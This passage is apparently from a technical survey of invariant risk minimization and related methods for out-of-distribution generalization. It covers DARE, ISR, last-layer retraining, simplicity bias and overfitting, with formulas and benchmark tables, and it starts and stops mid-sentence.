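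But Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute most of IRM's gain to the equal weight it gives each environment. The invariance penalty does not seem to produce the gain, since IRM and reweighted ERM are within half a point of each other on every dataset, and IRM's accuracy tended to fall as its penalty grew.

This outcome agrees with the threshold theorem. In general, IRM's guarantee requires two more environments than there are environment-dependent features, so it covers only one such feature with three training environments and three with five. It is unclear whether IRM failed for the reason the theorem gives, because the classifiers were probably not exact IRM solutions. IRM needed an extra linear layer, which makes its objective non-convex even on frozen features, and it often diverged at the default learning rate. Training also ended once accuracy on held-out data from the training environments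 stopped improving, and that accuracy usually peaked within five epochs.

For DARE, Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that frozen features follow $x=A_e\epsilon$, where each environment has its own matrix $A_e$ and the label depends on $\epsilon$ in the same way everywhere. The model behind the threshold theorem instead assumes that every environment mixes the underlying features in the same way. DARE tries to undo the matrices $A_e$ by multiplying each environment's features by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma_e$ is their covariance, so that all directions have equal variance. It also requires the classifier to assign all classes equal probability at each environment's average feature vector. For a new environment, it uses the average of the training environments' matrices.

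To test whether this adjustment makes environments more alike, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for each environment and measured the cosine similarity of the weights (1 means the same direction). On VLCS, the adjustment raised the average similarity from 0.20–0.44, depending on the test environment, to 0.59–0.72. On PACS, it rose from about 0.8 to 0.9. Some of the disagreement between environments therefore comes from stretched or rotated features, which an invariance objective would discard but DARE can still use. However, similarity rose most on VLCS, the only dataset on which DARE did not beat ERM, so agreement between classifiers for known environments does not guarantee that they will work well in a new one.

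### Recovering the invariant features without IRM

Invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR), a 2022 method by Wang and colleagues, applies the linear model more literally. Its first version, ISR-Mean, uses principal component analysis of the positive class's averages to find the directions in which the average is the same in every environment, and keeps only those. Its second, ISR-Cov, keeps the directions in which the positive class's covariance is the same in every environment. Both then fit an ordinary linear classifier to the features along the remaining directions.

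The class averages from $E$ environments differ in at most $E-1$ directions, so ISR-Mean needs $d_e+1$ environments. In the original example with two environment-dependent features, the positive-class averages are $(0.5,2,0)$ in A and $(0.5,1,1)$ in B. They differ only along $(0,1,-1)$, so the method keeps $z_{e,1}+z_{e,2}$, which averages 2 in both environments but $-2$ in C. If C is added to the training set, the averages differ in a second direction and the method keeps only $z_c$.

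ISR-Cov can isolate $z_c$ using only environments A and B, because the variance of both environment-dependent features rises from 1 to 2 from A to B, while the variance of $z_c$ stays the same.

Wang and colleagues tested ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov on the two classification problems of Aubin and colleagues, with five environment-dependent features. On the Gaussian problem, ISR-Mean matched the oracle once there were more than five environments, as predicted. ISR-Cov needs the variance to differ between environments, which it doesn't in this problem, so Wang and colleagues also made a variant where it does. ISR-Cov matched the oracle on that variant with two environments. On the cows-and-camels problem, where IRMv1 was close to guessing, both methods needed only a few environments. These environments differ in how often the background matches the animal, which shifts the background's average along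 a single line, so ISR-Mean has only one direction to remove.

The method then moved to frozen features of trained networks. Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. CelebA asks for hair color, which is correlated with gender, and MultiNLI asks how two sentences are logically related, where negation words are correlated with contradiction. A group is a combination of label and environment-dependent feature, such as waterbirds on land, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group with the most errors:

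| Task and feature extractor | Ordinary last layer | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 trained by ERM | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 trained by ERM | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI, BERT language model trained by ERM | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| Waterbirds, pretrained CLIP image model | 53.0% | 71.8% | 55.8% |

These are large gains for a procedure taken from a linear model, and they show that linear operations can remove much of a network's reliance on background, gender or negation. But overall accuracy sometimes fell, for example from 95.1% to 90.1% with ISR-Cov on CelebA.

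The experiments are much less informative about the number of environments. In the Gaussian model, environments differ in how an environment-dependent feature relates to the label. In these experiments, the background feature itself defines the environment, with all water backgrounds in one and all land backgrounds in the other. Comparing waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land therefore reveals the background direction almost directly, whereas data from two hospitals would not offer such a clean comparison.

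With two environments, ISR-Mean can find only one direction, so Wang and colleagues set $d_e=1$. For ISR-Cov, they tuned $d_e$. They also shrank the features along the suspect directions instead of removing them. The results therefore do not test the predicted threshold. In the CLIP row, ISR-Cov gains less than 3 points, although its theory requires only two environments. This suggests that the covariance assumption does not hold for every extractor.

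### Retraining on balanced data

Last-layer retraining needs no theory of environments. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network with ERM, discard its last layer and fit a new one on a small set in which every group is equally common. In such a set the background says nothing about the bird. Worst-group accuracy rose on all four benchmarks:

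| Dataset | ERM | Last layer retrained on balanced data | GroupDRO, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

GroupDRO here uses group labels for the whole training set, while retraining needs them only for a validation set.

The networks learned to recognize birds even when every training image had the expected background. Worst-group accuracy in that case was 38.4%, but it rose to 94% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray. They conclude that retraining largely reduces the problem to choosing a good linear classifier on given features.

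Retraining the last layer has limits. In one experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a harder picture and made the digit predict the label perfectly in training. A last layer retrained on balanced data could still identify the harder picture from the network's features when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but did much worse when it was a photograph of a car or truck. On ImageNet, retraining the last layer on images without their original texture raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

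Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that, on medical data, retraining the last layer can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) extends the method to features from all layers. On skin-lesion images, most of the useful features came from the deeper layers, which gives some support for focusing on the end of the network.

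Whether the linear analysis transfers to the last layer depends more on the source of the improvement from retraining than on its size. Balanced data supply the information that an invariance objective has to infer from differences between environments. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why retraining had seemed to help even with unbalanced data. Their experiments did not support their first hypothesis, which was that the features of each class collapse to a single point during training and that refitting the last layer on new examples then produces a more robust boundary.

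Group balance explained the results better. When the held-out set had the same balance as the training set, retraining did not improve on ERM, while a better balance raised worst-group accuracy drastically. Two methods that appeared to work without group labels balanced the groups indirectly, one by balancing the classes and the other by giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong. Refitting a linear classifier on frozen features therefore finds the right classifier only if the data show which features are reliable.

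### Are learned features Gaussian?

Even if the features are sufficient, the linear-Gaussian formulas apply only if the features have roughly the assumed distribution. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested whether the features of networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs are Gaussian within each class and have the same covariance across classes. The Gaussian model of IRM requires both. If the covariances differ, the log-odds contain squared terms and a linear last layer is no longer optimal.

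If the features within a class are Gaussian with about a thousand dimensions, the lengths of the feature vectors should be nearly constant. In SwinV2-B, a strong image model with 1,024 features, the lengths varied far more, and the features had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. DeiT3's features were also heavy-tailed, but those of a vision transformer trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularization were close to Gaussian.

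Müller and Hein also measured the average squared relative deviation of each class's variance from the shared variance. The scores were 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3 and 0.05 for the third model. Their square roots give a typical deviation of about 50% for the first two and 22% for the third. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 reduced the first two scores to 0.12 and 0.15. *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (Eftekhari and Papyan, 2025) goes beyond rescaling, using a network layer that pushes features toward a normal distribution during training. How well the Gaussian assumption holds therefore depends on the architecture and the training recipe.

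These departures affect some of the linear results more than others. ISR-Mean uses only class averages, so heavy tails make its estimates noisier but do not invalidate its argument. IRM's guarantee is more vulnerable to them, as its failure in the two-bit model shows. The ImageNet measurements compare classes, not environments, so they do not show whether the invariant features keep the same distribution across hospitals.

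### Do the two kinds of features separate?

On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's class scores for an image are approximately the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Scores would also add in this way in a linear model with separate invariant and environment-dependent parts.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, obtained a less favorable result on images that join a handwritten digit to a harder picture, which is the invariant feature. They replaced one part of the image at a time, measured how much the network's output changed, and calculated the share of the change due to the harder picture. The share was 69.9% for ERM, 81.6% after last-layer retraining on balanced data, and 95.6% for a network trained on data without the correlation.

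Chew and Wang trace the problem to averaging each feature over all positions in the image. Before averaging, a feature may respond to the digit in one place and to the picture in another, and the average merges the two responses. When they replaced the average with a trained weighting of positions, the share rose to 95.2%.

The linear theory allows for features that respond to both parts, because it lets every observed coordinate mix the two kinds of features. A linear classifier can undo such a mixture if the map is linear and loses no information. The 81.6% is more troubling, because that classifier had balanced data and still did not separate the parts completely. Adding another trainable layer after the averaging raised the share only to 83.0%. Some of the remainder could come from estimating the classifier on a small balanced set. The loss in accuracy was moderate, as the trained weighting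 improved minority-group accuracy over last-layer retraining by 1 to 4 points across six datasets.

### How many directions vary between environments?

The threshold depends on $d_e$, which for frozen features is the number of directions whose relation to the label changes between environments. This number cannot exceed the number of features (2,048), but with three training environments that limit is no more useful than the number of pixels.

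A few environments might be enough if their means vary mostly in a few directions. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that DARE finds the best predictor in their model when there are at least as many environments as directions in which the environment means vary. With fewer environments, they bound the additional error by a quantity that shrinks like $\sqrt{r/E}$ for $E$ environments, where $r$ is the total variance of the environment means divided by their variance in the most variable direction. If one direction has variance 10 and 99 others have a combined variance of 10, $r$ is only 2, even though 100 directions vary. A few environments could then give a good predictor, with no sharp threshold at 100.

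However, the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest gap between the variances of successive directions, so it becomes very large when many directions vary by similar amounts. It is infinite whenever two or more directions do not vary at all, because the gap as defined is then zero. The gradual improvement is plausible, but proving it for realistic features would require a narrower definition of the gap.

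One measurement suggests that environments differ only moderately. The average of the training environments' adjustment matrices was close to the test environment's matrix, with a relative squared error of 0.02 to 0.04 on Office-Home, though it reached 0.22 for the sketches in PACS. These errors may be too low. Many environments had fewer images than features, so Rosenfeld and colleagues pulled every covariance estimate toward the same simple matrix. This alone makes the adjustment matrices agree in directions with almost no data, where their entries are largest.

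Common benchmarks also limit what can be measured, because four environments can reveal at most three directions in which class averages differ, even if more exist. To estimate $d_e$ for a hospital task, a researcher could compute the class averages of frozen features in dozens of hospitals and see whether the number of clearly varying directions levels off as hospitals are added. If it levels off at five, the linear theory gives a usable prediction for the last layer. If it keeps rising with every new hospital, the theory predicts that IRM will fail but can't be used to calculate how many hospitals would be enough.

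## Does training find the bad solutions that the theory proves to exist?

A failure theorem for an invariance objective proves the *existence* of a bad predictor, and sometimes also proves that this predictor has a better objective value than the optimal invariant predictor. It does not prove *selection*, meaning that gradient training returns the bad predictor, because training follows one path from one starting point and can end far from the best objective value. For example, when IRMv1 training starts from small weights, it never reaches the invariant predictor, even though that predictor exists and has the lower objective value.

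### Selection in the linear model

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether training finds the bad solutions described by their linear threshold theorem. They generated data from their own model, with 3 invariant and 6 environment-dependent features, and trained a linear predictor with IRM. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy. The environment-dependent features allowed 99.8% while their relation to the label held, but the test data reversed that relation. IRM behaved much like ERM and failed the test with up to 6 training environments, but performed about as well as the optimal invariant predictor with more than 6.

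That is close to what the theorem predicts, but training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless Rosenfeld and colleagues carefully tuned $\lambda$ and the learning rate. Below the threshold, such a collapse would give the same test accuracy as the theorem's bad solution. But the improvement above the threshold, with the same settings, favors the theorem's explanation.

With exactly 6 environments, training occasionally found the invariant solution even though a bad one still exists. Rosenfeld and colleagues conjecture that the bad solution has shrunk to a single point, which an optimizer can miss. Under the linear model's equations, the set of bad solutions is somewhat larger than one point, because the weights on the invariant features can also shift. Still, bad solutions become scarcer with each added environment, so training plausibly misses them more often.

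### A nonlinear predictor that looks invariant

Theorem 6.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues has the same data model as the linear theorem, except that the map $f$ from features to inputs can be nonlinear. In the simplified version, every environment-dependent feature has variance 1.

The proof builds a bad predictor by hand. Around the mean $\mu_e$ of each training environment, and around $-\mu_e$ for the other label, draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, with $\epsilon$ somewhat above 1. A Gaussian vector with $d_e$ coordinates of variance 1 usually has a length close to $\sqrt{d_e}$, so almost all training examples fall inside the balls. The feature extractor follows a simple rule:

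- If $z_e$ lies inside a ball, output $z_c$ and put zeros in place of $z_e$.
- If $z_e$ lies outside every ball, output both $z_c$ and $z_e$.

The last layer gives $z_c$ its optimal weights and gives $z_e$ the weights that ERM would choose. Inside the balls this is the optimal invariant predictor, and outside them it is the ERM predictor. The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

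$$p=\exp\left\{-\frac{d_e\,\min\left(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2\right)}{8}\right\}.$$

At $\epsilon=1.5$, this bound is about 0.73 for 10 environment-dependent features, 0.04 for 100, and $3\times10^{-14}$ for 1,000, so the theorem is informative only in high dimensions. The bound is conservative, since the actual share for 100 features is about 0.001.

The IRM penalty is nearly the same for this predictor as for the invariant one. Inside the balls, changing the last layer's weights on $z_e$ has no effect, because those weights multiply zeros. Only the examples outside contribute to the gradient on these weights, so the gradient is of order $p$. The penalty is the square of the gradient, so it is of order $p^2$, times a factor that grows with $d_e$ and with the size of the means. V-REx has the same weakness, because the error rate can differ between environments by at most $p$, which limits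 the variance of the error rates to at most $p^2/4$.

On the few examples outside the balls, the ERM predictor has the lower training risk. The gain is of order $p$, which outweighs a penalty of order $\lambda p^2$ for any fixed $\lambda$ once $p$ is small enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the bad predictor will often score better on IRM's penalized objective when $d_e$ is large.

### Which new environments expose it

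The bad predictor does harm only where new examples fall outside the balls. The theorem guarantees this for a new environment whose mean $\mu_{\text{new}}$ satisfies

$$\|\mu_{\text{new}}-y\,\mu_e\|\ \ge\ (\sqrt{\epsilon}+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}\qquad\text{for every training environment } e \text{ and both } y=\pm1,$$

with some $\delta>0$. The predictor then matches ERM on all but a share $q=\frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}e^{-\delta^2}$ of the new examples. Suppose also that the new mean is a sufficiently strong reversed combination of the training means, and that the ERM weights on $z_e$ predict reasonably well in every training environment. The error rate in the new environment then exceeds $0.975-q$.

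The theorem is stronger than its formula for $q$ suggests. With five training environments, $q$ is about 2 at $\delta=1$, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1, and it falls to 0.05 only at $\delta=2$. The formula is loose because the proof projects a Gaussian onto a line and assigns the result a variance $d_e$ times too large. With the correct variance and equal feature variances, the share inside the balls is at most $2E\,F(-\delta\sqrt{d_e})$, where $F$ is the standard normal distribution function. For five environments and 100 features, this bound is about 0.01 at $\delta=0.3$.

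Even less separation is usually enough. If a new environment's mean lies at distance $D$ from a training mean, an example from that environment has a squared distance of about $D^2+d_e$ from the training mean. The example therefore tends to fall outside the ball once $D$ exceeds $\sqrt{(\epsilon-1)d_e}$, or $0.71\sqrt{d_e}$ at $\epsilon=1.5$. If the environment means are random, with independent coordinates, a typical new environment, such as a new hospital, passes this last threshold when the variance of the means is more than a quarter of the variance within an environment.

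The most obvious test, reversing the mean of one training environment, would not expose this predictor, because the test examples would fall in the ball around $-\mu_e$, where the predictor doesn't use $z_e$ and works well. Theorem 6.1 also can't explain a failure on Colored MNIST. The test environment there reverses the usual pairing of color and label, but both colors appear with both kinds of digit during training, so only the proportions change.

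### Why existence is weak evidence here

At $d_e=1{,}000$, a training set of a million images would almost certainly contain no example outside the balls. The bad predictor and the invariant one would then agree on every training image and have the same loss and penalty. Even with unlimited data, the bad predictor's advantage would be of order $10^{-14}$, far below the precision of the 32-bit numbers commonly used to train networks. So the small $p$ that keeps the bad predictor's penalty low also means that learning it would barely improve the training objective.

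The construction also allows any other behavior outside the balls. A predictor could be invariant inside them and predict "cow" everywhere outside, or it could be invariant everywhere. The theorem shows that the objective and the training data together cannot guarantee good behavior far from the training environments. Any guarantee has to come from restrictions on the network or from the implicit bias of training.

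There are two reasons to doubt that training would find this function. The network would have to represent $z_c$, $z_e$ and the boundaries of up to $2E$ balls, even though $z_c$ alone gives the same training loss. It also could not easily store the ERM solution in units that are active only outside the balls, because a ReLU unit that outputs zero on every training example gets no gradient from the loss. Only weight decay, if used, would change its weights.

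It is easier to imagine a milder version of the problem, in which units that are active on the training data have effects of $z_e$ that cancel inside the balls but not outside. ERM pretraining makes this more plausible, because the network already relies on $z_e$ when the penalty takes effect. IRMv1 can then reduce this reliance for training inputs without removing it for other inputs. Since IRMv1 seems to need such pretraining on Colored MNIST, this possibility deserves more attention than the exact construction.

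Rosenfeld and colleagues report a training experiment for the linear theorem but none for the nonlinear one. Testing whether training finds the predictor constructed for the nonlinear theorem would require training a network with IRM on data with known $z_c$ and $z_e$. An experimenter could then hold $z_c$ fixed, move $z_e$ step by step away from the training means and record how strongly the output responds to $z_e$. The constructed predictor would show almost no response inside the balls around the training means and the full ERM response outside them, while a network that does not use $z_e$ would show no response at any distance. An intermediate curve would suggest that training had only partly removed the effect of $z_e$. Repeating the experiment from several random starts would show whether training regularly produces the same pattern.

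### A bias toward simple features

When several predictors fit the training data equally well, the implicit bias of training determines which one is learned. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes one such bias, *simplicity bias*, citing Shah and colleagues (2020) among others. In the usual account, the invariant feature and the environment-dependent one both predict the label perfectly, but gradient training tends to use the environment-dependent one because it is simpler to learn, for example because its relation to the label is closer to linear.

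An invariance objective offers no protection when a feature predicts the label perfectly in every training environment. Such a feature is invariant across those environments, so a confident predictor based on it has practically no loss and no penalty. More environments help only if at least one of them breaks the correlation.

Simplicity bias makes the bad predictor of Theorem 6.1 less likely, though, because that predictor computes everything the invariant one does and more. Whether the bias helps or hurts depends on which features the competing predictors need.

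### Failure when the invariant feature is easy

Nagarajan and colleagues ask why ERM also fails when the invariant feature is perfect and simple. They define a class of easy tasks to rule out other explanations. In these tasks, the invariant features completely determine the label and have the same distribution in every environment. Given the label, they are independent of the environment-dependent feature, which takes only two values in training. The learner sees the two kinds of feature separately, so it has nothing to disentangle.

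ERM still fails. In one experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues passed MNIST digits through a layer of random ReLU units, added one coordinate for the "background color", and fitted a *max-margin classifier*, the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Gradient training on the logistic loss approaches this classifier after a very long time. As the correlation between color and label in the training data rose from none to perfect, accuracy on data with the correlation reversed fell steadily.

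They attribute such failures to geometric and statistical skews that the correlation creates in the data. They also show that, in easy tasks without either skew, these linear models do not rely on the environment-dependent feature.

A small example shows how geometry can mislead a max-margin classifier. Take 100 training examples with an invariant coordinate equal to the label (±1) and an environment-dependent coordinate of ±2, which agrees with the label in 90 of them. Each example also has a private coordinate of size 10 that is zero for all the others, standing in for the details that make an image unique. Solving for the max-margin classifier gives these contributions to the score, where a positive total means a correct answer:

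| Example | Invariant coordinate | Environment-dependent coordinate | Private coordinate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 training examples that follow the correlation | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 10 training examples that break it | 0.33 | −0.43 | 1.10 | 1 |
| New example that breaks it | 0.33 | −0.43 | 0 | −0.10 |

The invariant coordinate alone would classify everything correctly, but the squared weights would sum to 1 instead of 0.33. Fitting the ten exceptions through their private coordinates takes smaller weights, so the classifier gets every training example right and every new exception wrong. If the correlation disappears, with 50 examples on each side, the weight on the environment-dependent coordinate is zero. It is also zero without private coordinates, however strong the correlation.

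A second effect comes from stopping training after a finite time. Drop the private coordinates, and let $a$ and $b$ be the sizes of the contributions from the invariant and the environment-dependent coordinate. If a share $s$ of the examples follows the correlation, the exponential loss (which resembles the logistic loss on confident correct answers) is

$$s\,e^{-(a+b)}+(1-s)\,e^{-(a-b)}.$$

For any $a$, the best $b$ is $\frac12\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, which is 1.10 at $s=0.9$ and 3.45 at $s=0.999$. The invariant contribution $a$ keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time (steps multiplied by step size). If the environment-dependent coordinate is large enough for training to fit it first, examples that break the correlation stay misclassified until a time of about $1/(2(1-s))$, which is about 5 at $s=0.9$ and 500 at $s=0.999$. In the limit, the environment-dependent coordinate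 has no effect on the classifier's decisions, but a real training run may end long before that.

Nagarajan and colleagues report that both skews occur in tasks built from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and affect fully connected networks and ResNets as well as linear models. The mechanism in the linear analysis therefore seems to carry over to deep networks, though that analysis concerns how ERM trains, not which predictors satisfy IRM's constraint. As in Aubin and colleagues' cows-and-camels problem, ERM would not need the environment-dependent feature if it had unlimited data and perfect optimization, so the number of environments does not explain the failure.

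### When varied environments favor invariance

Implicit bias can also work in the opposite direction. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, study a model in which training without any penalty finds the invariant solution, even though the pooled data favor a different one. Their problem is matrix sensing. Each input is a $d\times d$ matrix $X$, and the target is a weighted sum of its entries:

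$$y=\langle X,A^\star\rangle+\langle X,A^{(e)}\rangle.$$

The hidden weights $A^\star$ are the same in every environment, while $A^{(e)}$ varies between them. Both matrices have low rank, so each involves only a few directions. The learner's weights are $UU^\top$, where $U$ is a full $d\times d$ matrix that starts as a small multiple of the identity. Training minimizes squared error.

If every batch mixes all environments, training learns the invariant part $A^\star$ plus the average of the $A^{(e)}$. Xu and colleagues prove this for a case in which that average is as strong as $A^\star$. They also prove that training approaches $A^\star$ alone if each batch comes from a single environment and the steps are large.

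A version with one direction of each kind shows the mechanism. Let the invariant signal have strength 1 and the environment-dependent one strength $\xi_e$, and let $r$ and $u$ be the learner's weights on them. Without the small interaction terms, a step of size $\eta$ on environment $e$ gives

$$r\leftarrow r\left[1+\eta(1-r^2)\right],\qquad u\leftarrow u\left[1+\eta(\xi_e-u^2)\right].$$

While both weights are small, $r$ grows by a factor of $1+\eta$ per step and $u$ is multiplied by $1+\eta\xi_e$. Suppose that $\xi_e$ is $1+M$ in half the environments and $1-M$ in the other half, as in the simulations of Xu and colleagues, with their default step size of 0.05. The average strength is 1 whatever $M$ is, so pooled training can't tell the two signals apart and both grow by 5% per step. With single-environment batches, the order of multiplication doesn't matter but the spread does:

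| $M$ | Factor when $\xi_e=1+M$ | Factor when $\xi_e=1-M$ | Growth of $u$ over one step of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

A gain of 45% followed by a loss of 35% is a net loss, so at $M=8$ the weight $u$ shrinks while $r$ grows as before. In general, $u$ shrinks when $M$ exceeds $\sqrt{2/\eta+1}$, which is 6.4 here. Halving the step size raises this threshold to 9, which is why the method needs large steps.

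In the simulations the transition occurred at about $M=5$, somewhat below 6.4. Training length could explain the gap. At $M=5$ the weight $u$ still grows by about 2% per step, but it reaches only about 0.016 in the roughly 140 steps that $r$ takes to rise from 0.001 to 1. With much longer training, $u$ would catch up. Like the simulations, the theorem covers a run that stops after a set number of steps.

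The proof requires demanding conditions. The labels contain no noise apart from the varying signal, the invariant and environment-dependent directions are almost at right angles, and the environment-dependent directions barely interact with one another. Xu and colleagues say that recovery of $A^\star$ can fail when these interactions are as large as the main effects. The step size must lie between $24/M_2$ and $1/(64M_1)$, where $M_1$ bounds the strength of the varying signal and $M_2$ is a lower bound on its variance relative to one plus its average size. Such a step size exists only if $M_2>1{,}536\,M_1$. Since the variance cannot exceed $M_1^2$, $M_1$ must exceed 1,536 on a scale where the invariant signal has strength 1. The simulations succeed with far milder variation, so these constants probably reflect the method of proof.

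A more basic restriction is that $\xi_e$ must be negative in some training environments. If it is always positive, every step multiplies $u$ by more than 1, so $u$ cannot shrink under any ordering of batches. The environment-dependent signal must therefore reverse direction within the training data. In the standard Colored MNIST, color agrees with the label in both training environments, so this mechanism would give no protection.

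By contrast, the number of environments hardly matters. Two are enough for any number of environment-dependent directions if each direction varies strongly between them. The threshold for IRM differs because it comes from counting the equations that a bad solution must satisfy, whereas the result of Xu and colleagues depends on how strongly a bad weight fluctuates during training. In their model, the invariant solution is not a local minimum of the pooled loss, so an analysis of minima alone would miss it.

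The closest the theory comes to a neural network is a two-layer one with quadratic activations and a fixed second layer. Its output has the form $\langle xx^\top,UU^\top\rangle$, so it is a special case of matrix sensing, in which the invariant and varying features correspond to separate groups of units. The simulations use only the matrix model. For deep networks, the result is best taken as a reason to record batch composition and step size, since two runs that both count as ERM could learn different features.

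### Larger differences or a weaker shortcut?

At first sight, experiments on Colored MNIST support a general benefit of varied environments. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that ERM itself approaches the invariant predictor when the training environments differ more. They compared two versions of the task, in which color disagrees with the label at different rates, and tested on an environment where it disagrees 90% of the time:

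| Disagreement rates in training | Average agreement of color and label | ERM | V-REx | IRM | ERM on grayscale images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 85% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 15.2% | 64.5% |
| 10% and 50% | 70% | 49.5% | 49.4% | 57.4% | 64.5% |

ERM gains 21 points when the difference between environments is larger. But the larger difference also lowers color's average agreement with the label from 85% to 70%, while shape is right 75% of the time in both versions. When color and shape conflict, the best classifier for the pooled data follows color at 85% agreement and shape at 70%. ERM should therefore improve even if variation between environments has no effect of its own.

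This rival explanation is hard to rule out for training on pooled data. Mixing equal numbers of images with disagreement rates of 10% and 50% gives the same distribution as two identical environments at 30%. ERM doesn't use environment labels, so it should do just as well when the environments are identical. Zheng and Teng also gradually raised the gap between the two rates from 10 to 55 points, and test accuracy rose from 28% to 56%, but average agreement fell as the gap grew. The same problem affects their regression experiment, where the more varied data set also has a much noisier environment-dependent input.

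Their theorems do not distinguish between the explanations either. As stated, they give an upper bound on the error of any estimator, whatever the learning method. No such bound can hold for an estimator that ignores the data, and Fano's lemma, which they build on, gives a *lower* bound on error.

IRM's 42-point gain is harder to attribute to the average alone, because IRM uses the environment labels and its penalty grows with the difference between environments. But V-REx also uses those labels, and it gained no more than ERM.

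## What changes when data are finite and the network can fit all of them?

A network with enough parameters can fit every training label, even the wrong ones. Proofs that assume unlimited data don't cover this case, because no model can memorize an infinite sample. On a finite sample, memorization can satisfy an invariance objective without making the model invariant.

### Why the penalty vanishes

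Suppose the network classifies an example correctly with margin $m$, the product of its output and the label. With the logistic loss, the example adds $\log(1+e^{-m})$ to the risk and $-m/(1+e^m)$ to the gradient that IRMv1 penalizes. Both shrink roughly exponentially as $m$ grows. If all examples have the same margin, the values in each environment are:

| Margin | Loss | Size of the gradient | Penalty at λ = 10,000 |
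|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.033 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 0.002 |
| 15 | 0.0000003 | 0.000005 | 0.0000002 |

These numbers depend only on the margins, not on which features produced them. At a margin of 10, a memorizing network has an IRMv1 objective of about 0.004 over two environments. The invariant predictor for Colored MNIST gets the flipped labels wrong, so its objective on the training sample is higher, at 1.12, and minimizing IRMv1 favors the memorizing network.

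Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that overfitting is the main reason IRM performs poorly on deep models, and they show theoretically that IRM turns into ERM when the model overfits. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, show that if the risks of all training environments sum to at most $\delta$, the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to the multiplier is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast that gradient can change with the multiplier. If the gradient were larger, one gradient step on the multiplier would push the risk below zero, which is impossible.

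They read the bound too narrowly, as a warning about training environments that resemble each other. It holds however similar or different the environments are, and it requires only a low loss. Color alone cannot produce a low loss on Colored MNIST, where the best color-only predictor has an average loss of 0.42. The loss gets close to zero only if the network memorizes the training data or has a nearly perfect shortcut.

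When many classifiers fit the data and the IRMv1 penalty vanishes, the penalty does not determine which of them IRMv1 returns. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for linear classifiers on linearly separable data, the best IRMv1 solution approaches the max-margin classifier as weight decay goes to zero, as does ERM's. The proof concerns the minimum of the objective, not the path of training, but in the paper's simulations IRMv1 training without weight decay also ended very close to the max-margin classifier.

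### When fitting everything rules out invariance

Another objective might choose better among the classifiers that fit the data. The main theorem of Wald and colleagues limits that hope. Their model is a Gaussian one with a single invariant direction $\mu_c$ and a single environment-dependent direction $\mu_s$, at right angles to each other:

$$x\mid y\ \sim\ \mathcal N\left(y\,\mu_c+y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\ \sigma^2I\right).$$

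The two labels are equally common. Environments differ only in $\theta$, a number between $-1$ and $1$ that sets the strength and direction of the second feature's correlation with the label. The training set has $N_1$ examples with $\theta_1=1$ and $N_2$ examples with some other value $\theta_2$, and it records which environment each example came from. The input dimension $d$ is far larger than $N=N_1+N_2$.

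With unlimited data, this would be an easy problem for IRM. There is one environment-dependent direction and the variance is the same everywhere, so the linear theory requires only two environments.

Wald and colleagues measure success by the *robust error*, the highest error rate for any $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$. They define interpolation as classifying every training example correctly with a normalized margin above some $\gamma>0$, meaning that $y\langle w,x\rangle/\|w\|$ exceeds $\gamma\sqrt{\sigma^2d}$. The margin requirement excludes classifiers that handle each training point as a special case. For any target error $\epsilon>0$, their Theorem 1 says that there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension for which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99%:

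- **An invariant classifier is learnable.** A two-stage algorithm returns a linear classifier with robust error below $\epsilon$.
- **Interpolation is possible.** The average of $y\,x$ over the training examples, used as a weight vector, separates the data with a normalized margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
- **Interpolation precludes invariance.** If the directions $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, any learning rule whose classifier separates the data with margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least ½.

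The theorem requires more than 65 examples in each environment, $\gamma\le1/(4\sqrt N)$ and
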